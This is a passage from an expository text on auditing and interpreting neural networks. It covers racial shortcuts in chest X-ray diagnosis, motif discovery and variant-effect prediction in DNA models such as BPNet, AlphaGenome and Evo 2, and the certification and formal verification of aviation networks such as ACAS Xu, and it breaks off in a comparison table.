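Suppose that a network's last internal layer produces a list of numbers h, and that its diagnosis depends on the weighted sum w · h. Suppose also that a difference in race shifts h by v. The effect on the diagnosis is

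w · (h + v) − w · h = w · v

Suppose h has two numbers, one tracking cloudy lungs and the other tracking race. Then v might be (0, 1). If the weights w are (3, 0), w · v is zero and race has no effect on the diagnosis, even though anyone could read the patient's race from h. If the weights are (3, 0.5), race changes the score by 0.5.

Researchers often look for such information with a probe. They freeze the diagnostic network and train a new classifier to predict race from h. A successful probe shows that h contains the information, but it does not measure w · v. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021) concluded that this method cannot establish whether a network uses the information for its predictions. Sutariya and Petersen add that, in such studies, diagnostic networks encoded race about as strongly as a network trained on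 ordinary photographs rather than X-rays. Their own probe of a diagnostic network reached an AUC of only 0.64 on Boston images.

Gichoya and colleagues blur this distinction. They say that their study established no new racial disparities in performance, but also that models "appear to make use of this capability to produce different health outcomes". Their experiments cannot support the second claim, which rests on earlier evidence that diagnostic models miss disease more often in Black patients. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* calls it underdiagnosis when a model wrongly declares a patient healthy, and warns that such patients may go without treatment. Sutariya and Petersen report that these racial disparities tend to disappear once researchers account for age, sex and the mix of diseases.

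Researchers have several ways to gather evidence about what a network uses. They can resample the test set so that racial groups have similar ages and rates of disease, and compare errors again. When *Algorithmic encoding* corrected for such differences, the gaps in error rates shrank but did not vanish. Researchers can also train one network to predict both race and disease, and examine how the two tasks interact. Finally, they can train many networks that encode different amounts of information about race, and check whether those that encode more also perform less equally across groups.

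In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) took the last approach, training 3,456 models on Boston X-rays. Among models that detect fluid around the lungs, those that encoded race more strongly had larger gaps between Black and White patients in how often they missed the condition (a correlation of 0.71). Yang and colleagues conclude that the models use demographic shortcuts. The correlation is consistent with that, but a change in training could also have affected both the encoding and the gap without one causing the other.

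### Fairness corrections at a new hospital

Yang and colleagues also tried to correct the models. Some methods gave more weight to groups with few examples or poor results. Others trained the model to make demographic information hard for a second network to recover. On new images from Boston, several methods nearly closed the gaps between groups with little loss of AUC.

The improvement in fairness often did not carry over to other hospitals. The researchers examined 16 combinations of a diagnosis and a patient attribute, such as age or race. In five of them, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more the relationship was only weakly positive. Overall accuracy carried over much more reliably. Only two of the six X-ray collections recorded race, so the evidence on race comes only from moving models from Boston to Stanford.

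Probes were useful for choosing between models. The models that encoded the least demographic information were, on average, fairer at new hospitals than those with the smallest fairness gaps in Boston. An auditor can therefore treat a strong probe result as a warning, although it does not prove that a diagnosis depends on race.

The corrections also had a drawback. Among models that detected healthy X-rays, those with more equal error rates across groups had less equal calibration, meaning that a predicted risk of 30 per cent was closer to the true rate in some groups than in others. If a disease is more common in one group, a model generally cannot have both equal error rates and accurate risks for every group. Yang and colleagues add that a demographic attribute can be a real cause of disease, as sex is for breast cancer, and that a model should then weight it in proportion to its effect.

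### Equal ranking and unequal errors

Error rates can differ between groups even if a model distinguishes sick from healthy patients equally well in each. Suppose a model's scores in group A average 0 for healthy patients and 2 for sick patients, and are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. In group B every score is 0.5 higher. The AUC is 0.92 in both groups. But if the model reports disease at any score above 1.5, it wrongly flags about 7 per cent of healthy patients in group A and 16 per cent in group B. It detects about 69 per cent of sick patients in group A and 84 per cent in group B.

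Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested 117 diagnostic models on chest X-rays at each of two hospitals. None had a statistically significant difference in AUC between racial groups, but many had significantly different false-alarm rates between the groups. At one hospital, 107 models did, with a median difference of 12 per 100 X-rays without the finding. At the other, 54 did, with a median difference of 6.

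The pattern also appeared when the part of the network that processes the image was untrained, with random weights. This shows that a gap can arise without a network that has learned to extract race from X-rays. It does not rule out shortcuts, because a simple classifier still learned to diagnose from the untrained part's output. The study may have missed modest differences in AUC, since one of the hospitals had only 515 Black patients in its test set.

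These findings suggest that a hospital should check the threshold before retraining its model. But Lotfinia and colleagues did not test a correction, and using a separate threshold for each racial group would make race an explicit part of the decision. Lotter avoided this by setting separate thresholds for X-rays taken from different directions. Lotfinia and colleagues report that this reduced a racial difference in underdiagnosis.

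### Mapping several shortcuts at once

An auditor who knows which attribute to investigate can learn more from saliency maps. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) compares maps from three networks: the diagnostic network under audit, one that predicts the sensitive attribute, and one that makes the same diagnosis but was trained on data in which the attribute and the disease were roughly unrelated.

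The method divides each map into a grid and ranks the squares by importance, which gives the lists a, s and r for the three networks in that order. The shortcut score for an image is

ρ = corr( a − â(r), s − ŝ(r) )

â(r) and ŝ(r) are the best linear predictions of a and s from r. Subtracting them removes what can be linearly predicted from the third network's map. A high score means the audited network and the attribute network still emphasise similar places after this subtraction. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025), by members of the same team, combined all images into one map. The new method sorts images into groups, so it can show different shortcuts in different patients.

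Achara and colleagues tested it on Stanford X-rays, using recorded sex instead of race. They built a strong shortcut into the training data by choosing images so that 90 per cent of the women and 10 per cent of the men had fluid around the lungs. The shortcut maps concentrated on the breast shadow or areas below the lungs, while the maps of legitimate evidence highlighted the lungs.

The researchers then weakened the network's internal features at the shortcut locations and strengthened those at the legitimate locations. In a vision transformer, a common type of image network, this cut the accuracy gap between the best and worst subgroups from 36.9 to 24.1 percentage points and raised overall accuracy by 3.2 points. In a ResNet, an older type, the gap barely changed on average.

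Race would probably be harder than sex, because a breast shadow has a definite place and its link to sex is obvious. In collections of tissue and skin images, the shortcut was the images' source, which could affect colour or texture throughout an image, and suppressing shortcut locations did not reliably narrow the gap. The method also needs records of the attribute, and Achara and colleagues warn that their maps do not prove what caused a prediction.

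### Acting on a signal without a name

Even when nobody can name the signal, an auditor can intervene on it by changing the images and measuring the effect on the diagnoses. Before training diagnostic networks on X-rays, Sutariya and Petersen cropped the images to a rectangle around the lungs, masked everything outside the lungs, or evened out local contrast. The table gives their results for networks trained on Boston images and tested on Stanford images. The last column is the average difference in diagnostic AUC between racial groups.

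| Preparation | AUC for race (probe) | AUC for diagnosis | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Cropping | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| Masking | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| Local contrast | 0.624 | 0.738 | 0.071 |

Sutariya and Petersen recommend cropping, which reduced the information about race and made diagnosis almost no worse. But masking removed the most information about race without narrowing the difference between groups, and adjusting the contrast narrowed the difference slightly without removing any of that information. If the networks' use of race had caused most of the difference, it should have shrunk along with the information about race. The changes are small enough to be partly due to chance, and on Boston images cropping slightly widened the difference.

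An auditor who looked only at the probe would have preferred masking, the worst of the three for patients. Comparing errors by group is therefore essential, and it requires a record of each patient's race. Deleting that record would prevent the comparison without hiding race from the model. *Bias in vital signs* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can learn race even from vital signs. Gichoya and colleagues recommend including self-reported race in imaging datasets so that auditors can compare errors by group.

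The comparison also has to take place where the model will be used. Yang and colleagues call for continuously monitoring each group's results, because a model that its developer says is fair may not be fair at another hospital. In MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, Haoran Zhang, one of the study's lead authors, advises hospitals to train models on their own data if they have enough.

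Even local error rates depend on the diagnoses used to calculate them. If doctors have missed a disease more often in one group, a model that repeats their mistakes will appear accurate for that group. To discover this, an auditor would need better evidence of who was ill, such as a later scan or laboratory test.

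## Models that read DNA sequences

Experts can recognise a lung in an X-ray, but nobody can look at a string of DNA letters (A, C, G and T) and say which ones should matter. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, says this makes DNA models harder to steer than text or image models.

Transcription factors are proteins that attach to DNA at short patterns of letters, called motifs, and turn nearby genes up or down. Researchers train models to predict from a stretch of DNA where these proteins bind, or whether a mutation would disrupt a gene's activity. Biologists already know many motifs, but much less about how motifs work in combination. Unlike radiologists, they can change chosen letters in living cells and measure what happens, so they can sometimes test a model's criterion by experiment even when no expert can judge it.

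### Predicting where four proteins bind

In *Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax*, Avsec, Weilert and colleagues (2021) presented BPNet, a neural network. They studied Oct4, Sox2, Nanog and Klf4, four transcription factors active in mouse embryonic stem cells. Their laboratory method uses an enzyme to trim the DNA back to the edge of each attached protein, so the ends of the fragments show, almost to the exact letter, where the protein was attached. The team found 147,974 regions with significant binding, each 1,000 letters long. They trained BPNet to predict from a region's sequence the total number of fragments and how the fragment ends are spread across the letters.

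On three chromosomes held out of training, BPNet located the positions with the most fragments about as accurately as a repeat experiment did. It was much worse at predicting the total number of fragments in each region, with a correlation of 0.62 between predicted and measured totals, compared with 0.94 between repeat experiments. The researchers had expected a gap, because the total may also depend on more distant DNA and on how tightly the cell has packed the region.

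Testing on held-out chromosomes cannot reveal a shortcut that comes from the laboratory method, because the same method produced all the data. The BPNet team therefore ran a control experiment to measure the method's bias. During training, they gave the network the control results as a separate input so that the part that reads DNA would not learn the bias.

### Changing one letter at a time

The simplest way to find out which letters a model uses is to change each one and run the model again. Suppose a model predicts 100 units of binding for the invented sequence CTGAG. The table shows its predictions after each possible single-letter change. A letter's score is 100 minus the average of the three predictions made after changing it.

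| Original letter | Changed to A | Changed to C | Changed to G | Changed to T | Average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 100 | – | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| T | 40 | 55 | 40 | – | 45 | 55 |
| G | 10 | 10 | – | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| A | – | 20 | 35 | 20 | 25 | 75 |
| G | 90 | 100 | – | 95 | 95 | 5 |

Even someone who knows no biology could find TGA from the high scores. The scores correctly describe how the model responds to single changes, but they can miss a pattern the model relies on if it occurs twice. If a sequence had two copies of TGA and either was enough for the model to predict full binding, no single change would lower the prediction, so every letter would score zero.

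A region of 1,000 letters needs 3,000 altered sequences, so Avsec and colleagues used a faster method called DeepLIFT. It compares the output f(x) for a sequence x with the output f(r) for a reference input r, and divides the difference among the letters:

f(x) − f(r) = Σ cᵢ

Here cᵢ is the score of letter i. The reference contained only zeros, with no letters. The team chose it because it produced the scores that agreed best with those from changing letters one at a time.

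### From scores to motifs

A second program, TF-MoDISco, collected short stretches with high scores from across the genome, lined up the similar ones and grouped them. It then averaged the scores at each position in a group to produce a motif. This gave 51 motifs, 18 of them more than 40 letters long. Most of the long ones overlapped known repeats, mainly the remains of ancient viruses that had copied themselves around the genome. BPNet's scores highlighted only the shorter parts of the copied stretches that affected predicted binding, whereas counting letters would have made the whole stretch look important.

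The other 33 patterns looked like ordinary binding motifs. Some were nearly identical, so the researchers chose 11 to represent them all. Several were well known. Two belonged to Zic3 and Esrrb, proteins the team had not measured, and further binding experiments confirmed both. Using the 11 motifs, the team mapped 241,005 sites that contributed to BPNet's predictions.

The motifs found depend on what the model predicts. *Widespread low-affinity motifs enhance chromatin accessibility and regulatory potential in mESCs* compared networks that predict protein binding with one that predicts how accessible the DNA is. The accessibility network yielded the expected motifs for four of five proteins but none for Nanog. That result alone would not justify concluding that Nanog's motif plays no part in the cell.

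### A rule about spacing, and a test in cells

To study combinations, Avsec and colleagues placed one motif in random DNA and recorded the height of the predicted binding peak, h_A. They then added a second motif at distance d and recorded the new height of the same peak, h_AB. The ratio

h_AB / h_A

measures how much the second motif helps. If the peak rises from 50 to 75, for example, the ratio is 1.5.

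For Nanog, the ratio rose and fell as the distance increased. Scores around Nanog's motifs followed the same pattern, repeating about every 10.5 letters. DNA is a spiral that makes a full turn every 10 to 11 letters, so sites separated by whole turns face the same side. BPNet had not been given any information about the spiral. The pattern also appeared in the distances between real Nanog sites, in the original binding measurements, and in five networks trained on different parts of the data. *MEPP*, which looks for correlations between a motif's position and measured binding, found a similar spacing of about 10 letters between Sox2 and Nanog motifs.

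BPNet also predicted that help goes in one direction. A Sox2 site increased Nanog binding nearby, but a Nanog site did little for Sox2.

The team tested these predictions with CRISPR, a tool for editing DNA. They picked a region with a Sox2 site and a Nanog site about 120 letters apart, and broke one or the other by changing two letters. They made three separate cell lines for each edit. Both edits had the effects BPNet had predicted. Breaking the Sox2 site removed Sox2 there, almost eliminated Nanog binding close to that site and reduced binding at the Nanog site. Breaking the Nanog site removed Nanog there and weakened its rhythmic binding in the surrounding DNA, but had no noticeable effect on Sox2.

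These edits confirm that Sox2 helps Nanog bind in that region and not the reverse. They are weaker evidence for the spacing rule, because they broke sites without moving any. A more direct test would compare inserting about five letters between two sites, which turns one to the opposite side of the spiral, with inserting ten. The edits also don't explain the rhythm. Proteins on the same side may touch and stabilise each other, or Nanog may bind more readily to the exposed side of DNA wrapped around the proteins that package it.

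Changing a site's letters in the computer shows whether BPNet depends on that site, which tests whether the explanation is faithful to the model. Making the same change in a cell shows whether Nanog depends on the site too.

### AlphaGenome and a leukaemia mutation

Žiga Avsec, the first author of the BPNet paper, also led work at Google DeepMind on a much larger model, AlphaGenome. Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues (2026) described it in *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*. The model takes in a million letters of DNA and predicts 5,930 sets of measurements from human cells and tissues. To assess a genetic variant, a user runs the model on the sequence with and without it and compares the predictions. AlphaGenome matched or beat the best available competitor in 25 of 26 tests of variant effects. It predicted whether a variant raises or lowers a gene's activity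 for 41 per cent of known cases when the researchers set the threshold so that 90 per cent of those predictions were right. Borzoi, an earlier model, did so for 19 per cent.

The team also examined mutations that activate TAL1, a gene involved in a form of leukaemia. AlphaGenome correctly predicted that one of them, which inserts a few letters 7,500 letters away from the gene, would increase TAL1's activity. The researchers then changed the letters around the insertion site one at a time. In the normal sequence, no change within 40 letters of the site affected the prediction. In the mutated sequence, the letters that affected the prediction formed a motif for the protein MYB, which earlier laboratory work had identified as the cause.

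The same scan highlighted a nearby motif that resembles those of the ETS family of proteins. This motif affected the prediction only when the insertion was present, and its role is unknown. Its position next to a correctly identified motif makes it worth investigating, but does not show that the cell uses it. The paper reports no new experiment on either motif.

### Named features inside Evo 2

BPNet and AlphaGenome learned from laboratory measurements, whereas Evo 2 learned mostly from DNA itself. *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* explains that Evo 2 learned by predicting the next letter of DNA, as a language model predicts the next word. According to Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, the model's training data came from all domains of life, including bacteria, plants, animals and the viruses that infect bacteria. The institute released the model in February 2025, and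 *Nature* published a paper on it in 2026.

Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on Evo 2 to find recurring features inside the network. Researchers compare these features with existing labels for parts of genomes. Arc Institute's *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer* displays the features that match known genomic concepts, ranked by how accurately they match. This ranking can show that a model has learned familiar biology, but it would omit a feature that tracks something undiscovered, because there is no label for that feature to match.

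One of Evo 2's features became active at prophages, which are stretches of viral DNA inserted into bacterial genomes. In *LAMBDA*, Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026) tested this feature on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. It picked out the prophages cleanly in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or became active elsewhere. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.636 after the team smoothed and filtered the signal. A classifier trained on Evo 2's internal activity scored 0.680, and the best conventional tool scored about 0.79. The label "prophage" therefore only roughly describes what this feature detects.

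Most of these findings rest on a match to existing knowledge. Far fewer have had a new experiment of their own:

| Criterion or feature | Match to existing evidence | New experiment |
|---|---|---|
| BPNet: Zic3 and Esrrb motifs | Known motifs | Yes, the team measured both proteins' binding |
| BPNet: Sox2 helps Nanog | The two proteins were known to interact | Yes, edits in one region |
| BPNet: spacing of about 10.5 letters | Visible in the genome and in binding data | Indirect, because the edits did not change the spacing |
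| AlphaGenome: MYB motif near TAL1 | Found in earlier experiments | No |
| AlphaGenome: ETS-like motif near TAL1 | Role unknown | No |
| Evo 2: prophage feature | Good in some genomes, poor in others | No, the test used existing records |

Even a good match can leave the protein uncertain. *Synergistic and antagonistic activities of IRF8 and FOS enhancer pairs* used a related network to find motifs near a gene in immune cells and looked them up in JASPAR, a reference database. Related proteins often have very similar motifs, so the researchers warn that their identifications still need experimental validation. JASPAR now includes motifs derived from BPNet for 240 human transcription factors (*JASPAR 2026*), after checks against evidence from test-tube experiments. Those checks keep out errors, but they may also exclude real patterns that occur only in living cells.

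### Error or discovery?

When a model relies on a pattern that no biologist recognises, it may have learned a quirk of the data or something true that experts had missed.

Nanog supports the case of those who would trust predictive accuracy. Earlier studies had disagreed about its motif and overlooked the motif's regular spacing. Conventional methods search for unusually common patterns, but some of the letters that mattered around Nanog sites were not common. An auditor who rejected every unfamiliar criterion would have rejected what BPNet learned about Nanog. Experiments can also test only a small share of the models' predictions, since BPNet mapped 241,005 sites and the team edited two. London's argument about aspirin, which doctors prescribed for decades without knowing how it worked, also applies here.

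The viral remains are the best counterexample. Avsec and colleagues found that 83 per cent of the most common exact distances between motifs came from this copied DNA. Those distances are real and would help a model to predict, but many may only reflect how a virus was built. Holding out a few chromosomes would not expose a model that relied on these distances, because the copies are scattered across the genome. Testing a mechanism by editing the sequence makes it much harder to confuse with shared ancestry.

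A model that is accurate on existing DNA also may not accurately predict the effects of changing it. For 17,675 variants that affect gene activity, AlphaGenome's predictions had a correlation of 0.50 with the measured effects. The correlation fell to 0.10 when the researchers compared only the sizes of the effects, regardless of direction. They had not yet tested the model on the complete genomes of individual people, on which similar models are known to be weak.

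*LAMBDA* gives some idea of how often unexpected predictions turn out to be discoveries. Across the 80 genomes, at least two models agreed on 305 possible prophages that were missing from the published records. Lindsey and colleagues reviewed the genes in each one:

| Result of the review | Regions |
|---|---|
| Likely virus | 22 |
| Possible virus | 92 |
| Weak signs of a virus | 113 |
| Other DNA that can move between bacteria, or probably can | 47 |
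| Unlikely to be a virus | 31 |

Only 22 of the 305 candidates were likely discoveries, but counting all 305 as errors would have hidden them. The researchers think most of the doubtful regions are real mobile DNA that resembles a prophage, which the models detected but mislabeled. Fewer than half of the candidates supported by at least ten models were likely viruses, so agreement between models was not enough to confirm a discovery. The review relied on reading genes, and the 22 have not yet been tested in a laboratory.

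The amount of evidence required should depend on how the model is used. A biologist choosing which mutations to study next can rely on the model's accuracy, because a wrong prediction wastes one experiment. Someone who wants to claim that a motif controls a gene, or to design DNA for a treatment, needs to know what happens when the motif changes, which only an intervention can show.

### Clinics rely on calibration

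Clinical laboratories have to classify variants before all the mechanisms are understood. Under widely used guidelines, such as those of the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, a prediction tool's score counts as one piece of evidence alongside others, including how the variant is inherited in a family. The weight of the score depends on calibration against variants whose effects are already known, and the tool does not have to show which DNA letters it used.

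Suppose that 40 per cent of known harmful variants score above some threshold, but only 2 per cent of harmless ones do. A score above the threshold multiplies the odds of harm by 40/2 = 20. If a variant had a 10 per cent chance of being harmful beforehand, its odds rise from 1:9 to 20:9, a probability of about 69 per cent. That would be useful evidence, though not enough for a diagnosis.

AlphaGenome has some of the evidence that a clinic would want. Many harmful variants disrupt splicing, the step in which a cell cuts unneeded pieces out of a gene's RNA copy and joins the rest. Avsec and colleagues tested whether AlphaGenome could pick out the harmful variants in ClinVar, a public archive of clinical interpretations. One test combined variants deep inside the removed pieces with variants that leave the protein's sequence unchanged. AlphaGenome scored 0.66 on a measure where 1 is perfect,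 and the best competitor scored 0.64. This measure shows how well a model ranks variants, but not how likely a given variant is to be harmful. The team lists calibration for particular tasks among the improvements still to make, and says that estimates of the model's certainty would help users.

Calibration holds only for variants like those used to calculate it. More than 98 per cent of the genetic variation observed in people lies outside the parts of genes that code for proteins, and the effects of most of these variants are unknown. A threshold set with variants close to a gene might not hold for variants far from it, especially since AlphaGenome still has difficulty with DNA more than 100,000 letters from the gene it controls.

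An explanation can show whether a prediction about an unfamiliar variant depends on a familiar mechanism. One variant that AlphaGenome's developers examined lowers the activity of the gene APOL4. The model predicted the drop, and changing nearby letters one at a time suggested that the variant damages a signal for splicing. A laboratory could check this by looking for abnormal RNA in cells that carry the variant, which it would not have known to look for from the score alone. If the scan had highlighted something like the unexplained motif near TAL1, the laboratory would have had less reason to extend the calibration to that variant.

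Goodfire proposes explaining Evo 2's predictions about variants by naming the biological features that each variant disrupts. Clinicians would find these names easier to judge than letter scores, but a familiar name can also make a wrong prediction convincing, and the prophage feature did not fit its name in every genome. Developers could test the explanations in the same way as the scores. For example, they could use RNA evidence to count how often predictions attributed to a damaged splicing signal are correct.

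## Neural networks in aircraft systems

Engineers understand flight much better than biologists understand how cells control genes. They can calculate where two aircraft will be in thirty seconds, so they usually know which features a system should use. But an aircraft can meet far too many situations for any test programme to cover.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) gives the safety target for large passenger aircraft as no more than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need about three billion flight hours without such a failure to demonstrate this by flying alone, which is more than 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft.

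### From requirements to code and tests

Manufacturers therefore control how engineers build and check each part. Under DO-178C, the main standard for software on commercial aircraft, engineers start from a requirement for the whole system, such as "warn the crew if the aircraft is below 1,000 feet with the landing gear up". They break it into requirements for the software, write code for each one and test the code against it. They also record which code serves which requirement, so a reviewer can trace each requirement to its code and each line of code to its requirement, and can spot lines that serve no requirement and may do something nobody intended.

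The tests must also exercise the code. For the most critical software, engineers must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Three tests are enough for the landing-gear warning. It should trigger when the aircraft is low with its gear up, but not when the aircraft is low with its gear down or high with its gear up.

A neural network breaks this chain at the code. The program that runs a network mostly repeats a few lines of multiplication and addition, so a single test can execute nearly all of it. But the network's behaviour depends on its weights, and a reviewer cannot trace an individual weight to a requirement. Valentin and colleagues say developers in practice often fall back on held-out tests, although DO-178C treats testing as only one part of verification.

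### What the European regulator asks for

In a March 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers to begin by defining an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the learned component may be used. For a runway camera, the domain might cover daylight approaches from five kilometres away down to 500 metres, with visibility of at least eight kilometres. The limits can depend on each other. For example, the maximum distance might shrink as visibility falls.

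Developers use the domain to decide which data to collect, and during flight a monitor can check that conditions are still inside it. The domain also defines which inputs a measured error rate applies to. But it covers only the conditions that somebody thought to list. If it specifies visibility and the height of the sun but not wet tarmac, the monitor will not flag glare from standing water.

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, states that developers get no further guidance on how to define these domains, and proposes a method. *LARD 2.0* (2026), which presents a collection of runway images, states that research on camera-based landing rarely describes its domain in detail.

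EASA's second concept, learning assurance, extends the usual controls from code to data and training. Developers must show that their data are correct, complete and representative of the domain, and that the trained model performs well on new data and stays reliable under all foreseeable conditions.

EASA doesn't yet trust this evidence for the most safety-critical functions. Aviation authorities grade components by the harm a failure could cause, from level A for catastrophic failures down to level D. EASA says it will at first accept components trained on labelled examples only at level C or below, and those trained on unlabelled data only at level D. A network whose failure could by itself crash an airliner would therefore not qualify, however good its test results. Developers must also freeze the model before approval, so it cannot keep learning in service.

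### Explanations for engineers, investigators and crews

The concept paper has separate explainability objectives for the people who build, approve or investigate a system and for the people who use it in operation. Developers must identify everyone in the first group and what each needs to know. The explanations should at least clarify how inputs lead to outputs, help find bias that remains after training, and support the claim that the system has no unintended behaviours.

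The last aim is the hardest, because explanations of individual outputs cover only a sample. The methods EASA mentions include saliency maps and pictures of the inputs that most strongly activate part of a network. It calls the list illustrative, which is sensible because saliency maps produced false alarms in experiments with planted shortcuts. EASA also treats learning assurance as a prerequisite, because it considers explanations impractical if a system's basic performance can't be trusted.

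Several of the objectives concern monitoring more than explanation in the usual sense. The system must indicate how confident it is in each output, and check that its inputs stay within the operational design domain and its outputs within the expected performance. It must also provide data for recording, and an airborne system needs a memory that survives a crash so that investigators can reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs after an accident. The records don't explain why the network produced those outputs, but because the model is frozen, investigators could run the recorded inputs through an identical copy and apply explanation methods then.

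Pilots and air traffic controllers need a different kind of explanation because they have to act on it within seconds. EASA proposes assessing whether these explanations are understandable, relevant, valid, timely and at the right level of detail. An assistant that recommends a diversion airport needs this new kind of explanation because the crew must decide whether to follow the recommendation, whereas a display that only improves the detection of nearby traffic does not. EASA expects developers to weigh detail against the mental effort of reading it. The apartment-price experiments support this caution.

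EASA does not assume that explanations should increase trust. If an explanation shows the crew that the system is malfunctioning, they should trust the system less.

### Rules and standards in preparation

The concept paper is guidance that EASA has not yet turned into binding rules. On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. According to EASA, the specifications respond to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that the public had three months to comment.

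In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and operations with no human present. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) still described both documents as proposals.

Industry is writing its own standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has worked on the subject since 2019. The committee's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021) outlined what such a standard would need. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. Slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026, but the committee's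 page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists the document as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026.

The standard is meant to give manufacturers an agreed process for developing and certifying such products. Until it and the European rules are final, a manufacturer can use the concept paper to prepare an application, but EASA warns that following the paper does not guarantee approval.

### ACAS Xu and its lookup table

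The best-known attempt to prove properties of an aircraft neural network concerns ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system advises an aircraft how to turn when another comes near. Engineers first calculated the best advice for a huge number of situations and stored it in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for the certified computers on board an aircraft. Researchers then trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table, which together take up less than three megabytes.

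The system uses seven inputs:

- the distance to the intruder
- the direction of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading
- the intruder's heading, relative to the aircraft's own
- the aircraft's own speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two aircraft are no longer safely separated in height
- the previous advice

The last two inputs determine which of the 45 networks the system uses, and that network receives the other five. It scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed, and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system chooses the advice with the lowest score.

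Doshi-Velez and Kim argued that aircraft collision avoidance systems don't need explanations because they have a long record of safe use. A new neural network lacks that record, and it could give bad advice in situations that fall between the entries of its table.

### Proving a property for every input in a range

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, used formal verification to look for such faults. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property. A small example shows how this differs from testing. Take a network with one input x, between 0 and 10, and the output

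y = max(0, x − 4.2) − 2 max(0, x − 4.5) + max(0, x − 4.8)

The property to check is that y never exceeds 0.2. A tester who tries every whole-number value of x from 0 to 10 gets y = 0 each time. But y has a small spike between x = 4.2 and x = 4.8, and it reaches 0.3 at x = 4.5.

A verifier finds the spike by reasoning about cases. Each max term is either "off", giving 0, or "on", giving a straight line. Here the input range splits into four pieces:

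| Range of x | Output | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4.2 to 4.5 | x − 4.2 | 0.3 |
| 4.5 to 4.8 | 4.8 − x | 0.3 |
| 4.8 to 10 | 0 | 0 |

The output is a straight line within each piece, so its highest value there is at one end. The four pieces cover every input between 0 and 10, including the infinitely many that testing would miss. Checking the ends of the pieces therefore shows that y sometimes exceeds 0.2 but never exceeds 0.3.

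The max function is called a ReLU, and each ACAS Xu network has 300 of them. Checking each combination of on and off separately would mean checking 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this growth in the number of cases as the main obstacle for general-purpose verification tools.

The Reluplex program avoids checking most combinations of "on" and "off" ReLUs. It writes the network as linear equations and ReLU conditions, adds the condition that the desired property is false, and searches for an input that satisfies everything at once. During the search, it lets a ReLU's input and output values be temporarily inconsistent and repairs them later. It considers "on" and "off" separately only when the repairs don't resolve the inconsistency. If no input satisfies all the conditions, the property is proved. If the program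 finds one, the network violates the property on that input.

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on many of the networks and others on one. Four of them illustrate the possible results:

| Property in plain words | Result |
|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | Proved for 41 networks, undecided for 4 |
| If the intruder is close, straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network does not advise "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks checked |
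| If the aircraft are well separated in height, the network never advises a strong turn | Undecided for the one network checked |
| If the aircraft are well separated in height and the last advice was a weak left turn, the network advises the same again or "clear of conflict" | Disproved for the one network checked |

"Undecided" means the program ran out of time. *DeepSafe* (2017) describes the method as sound and complete, so in principle it would reach a correct answer given enough time. In practice, it uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers and can introduce errors into a proof.

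### How much one proof covers

The second property in the table needs exact limits before a computer can check it. "Close" means 1,500 to 1,800 feet, and "straight ahead" means within about 3.4 degrees of the aircraft's nose. The aircraft must be flying at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. The proof covers every combination of values within those limits, which even a million tests could not do.

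But the property applies to only about one part in 40 million of the networks' input space, which spans distances up to 60,760 feet, all directions, and speeds up to 1,200 feet per second. It also covers intruders on only one side of an exactly head-on course, up to about 2.4 degrees from it. An intruder just on the other side may be equally dangerous, but someone would have to state that case and prove it separately.

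A proof also doesn't show that the advice is good, because the networks imitate a table that rests on assumptions about how aircraft and pilots behave. EASA's concept paper has extra objectives for surrogate models, which approximate a more detailed model. Developers must record how accurate the original model is and address any uncertainty that the approximation adds. Both concerns apply to ACAS Xu.

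### Tests, proofs and explanations compared

ACAS Xu suits formal verification because each of its inputs is a physical quantity. An engineer can write "the intruder is straight ahead" as a range of angles. Nobody can write "this picture contains a runway" as a range of pixel values, since the same runway produces different pixels in rain, at dusk or from a slightly different height. The three kinds of evidence therefore do different work in the two systems:

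| Evidence | Collision-avoidance network | Runway camera |
|---|---|---|
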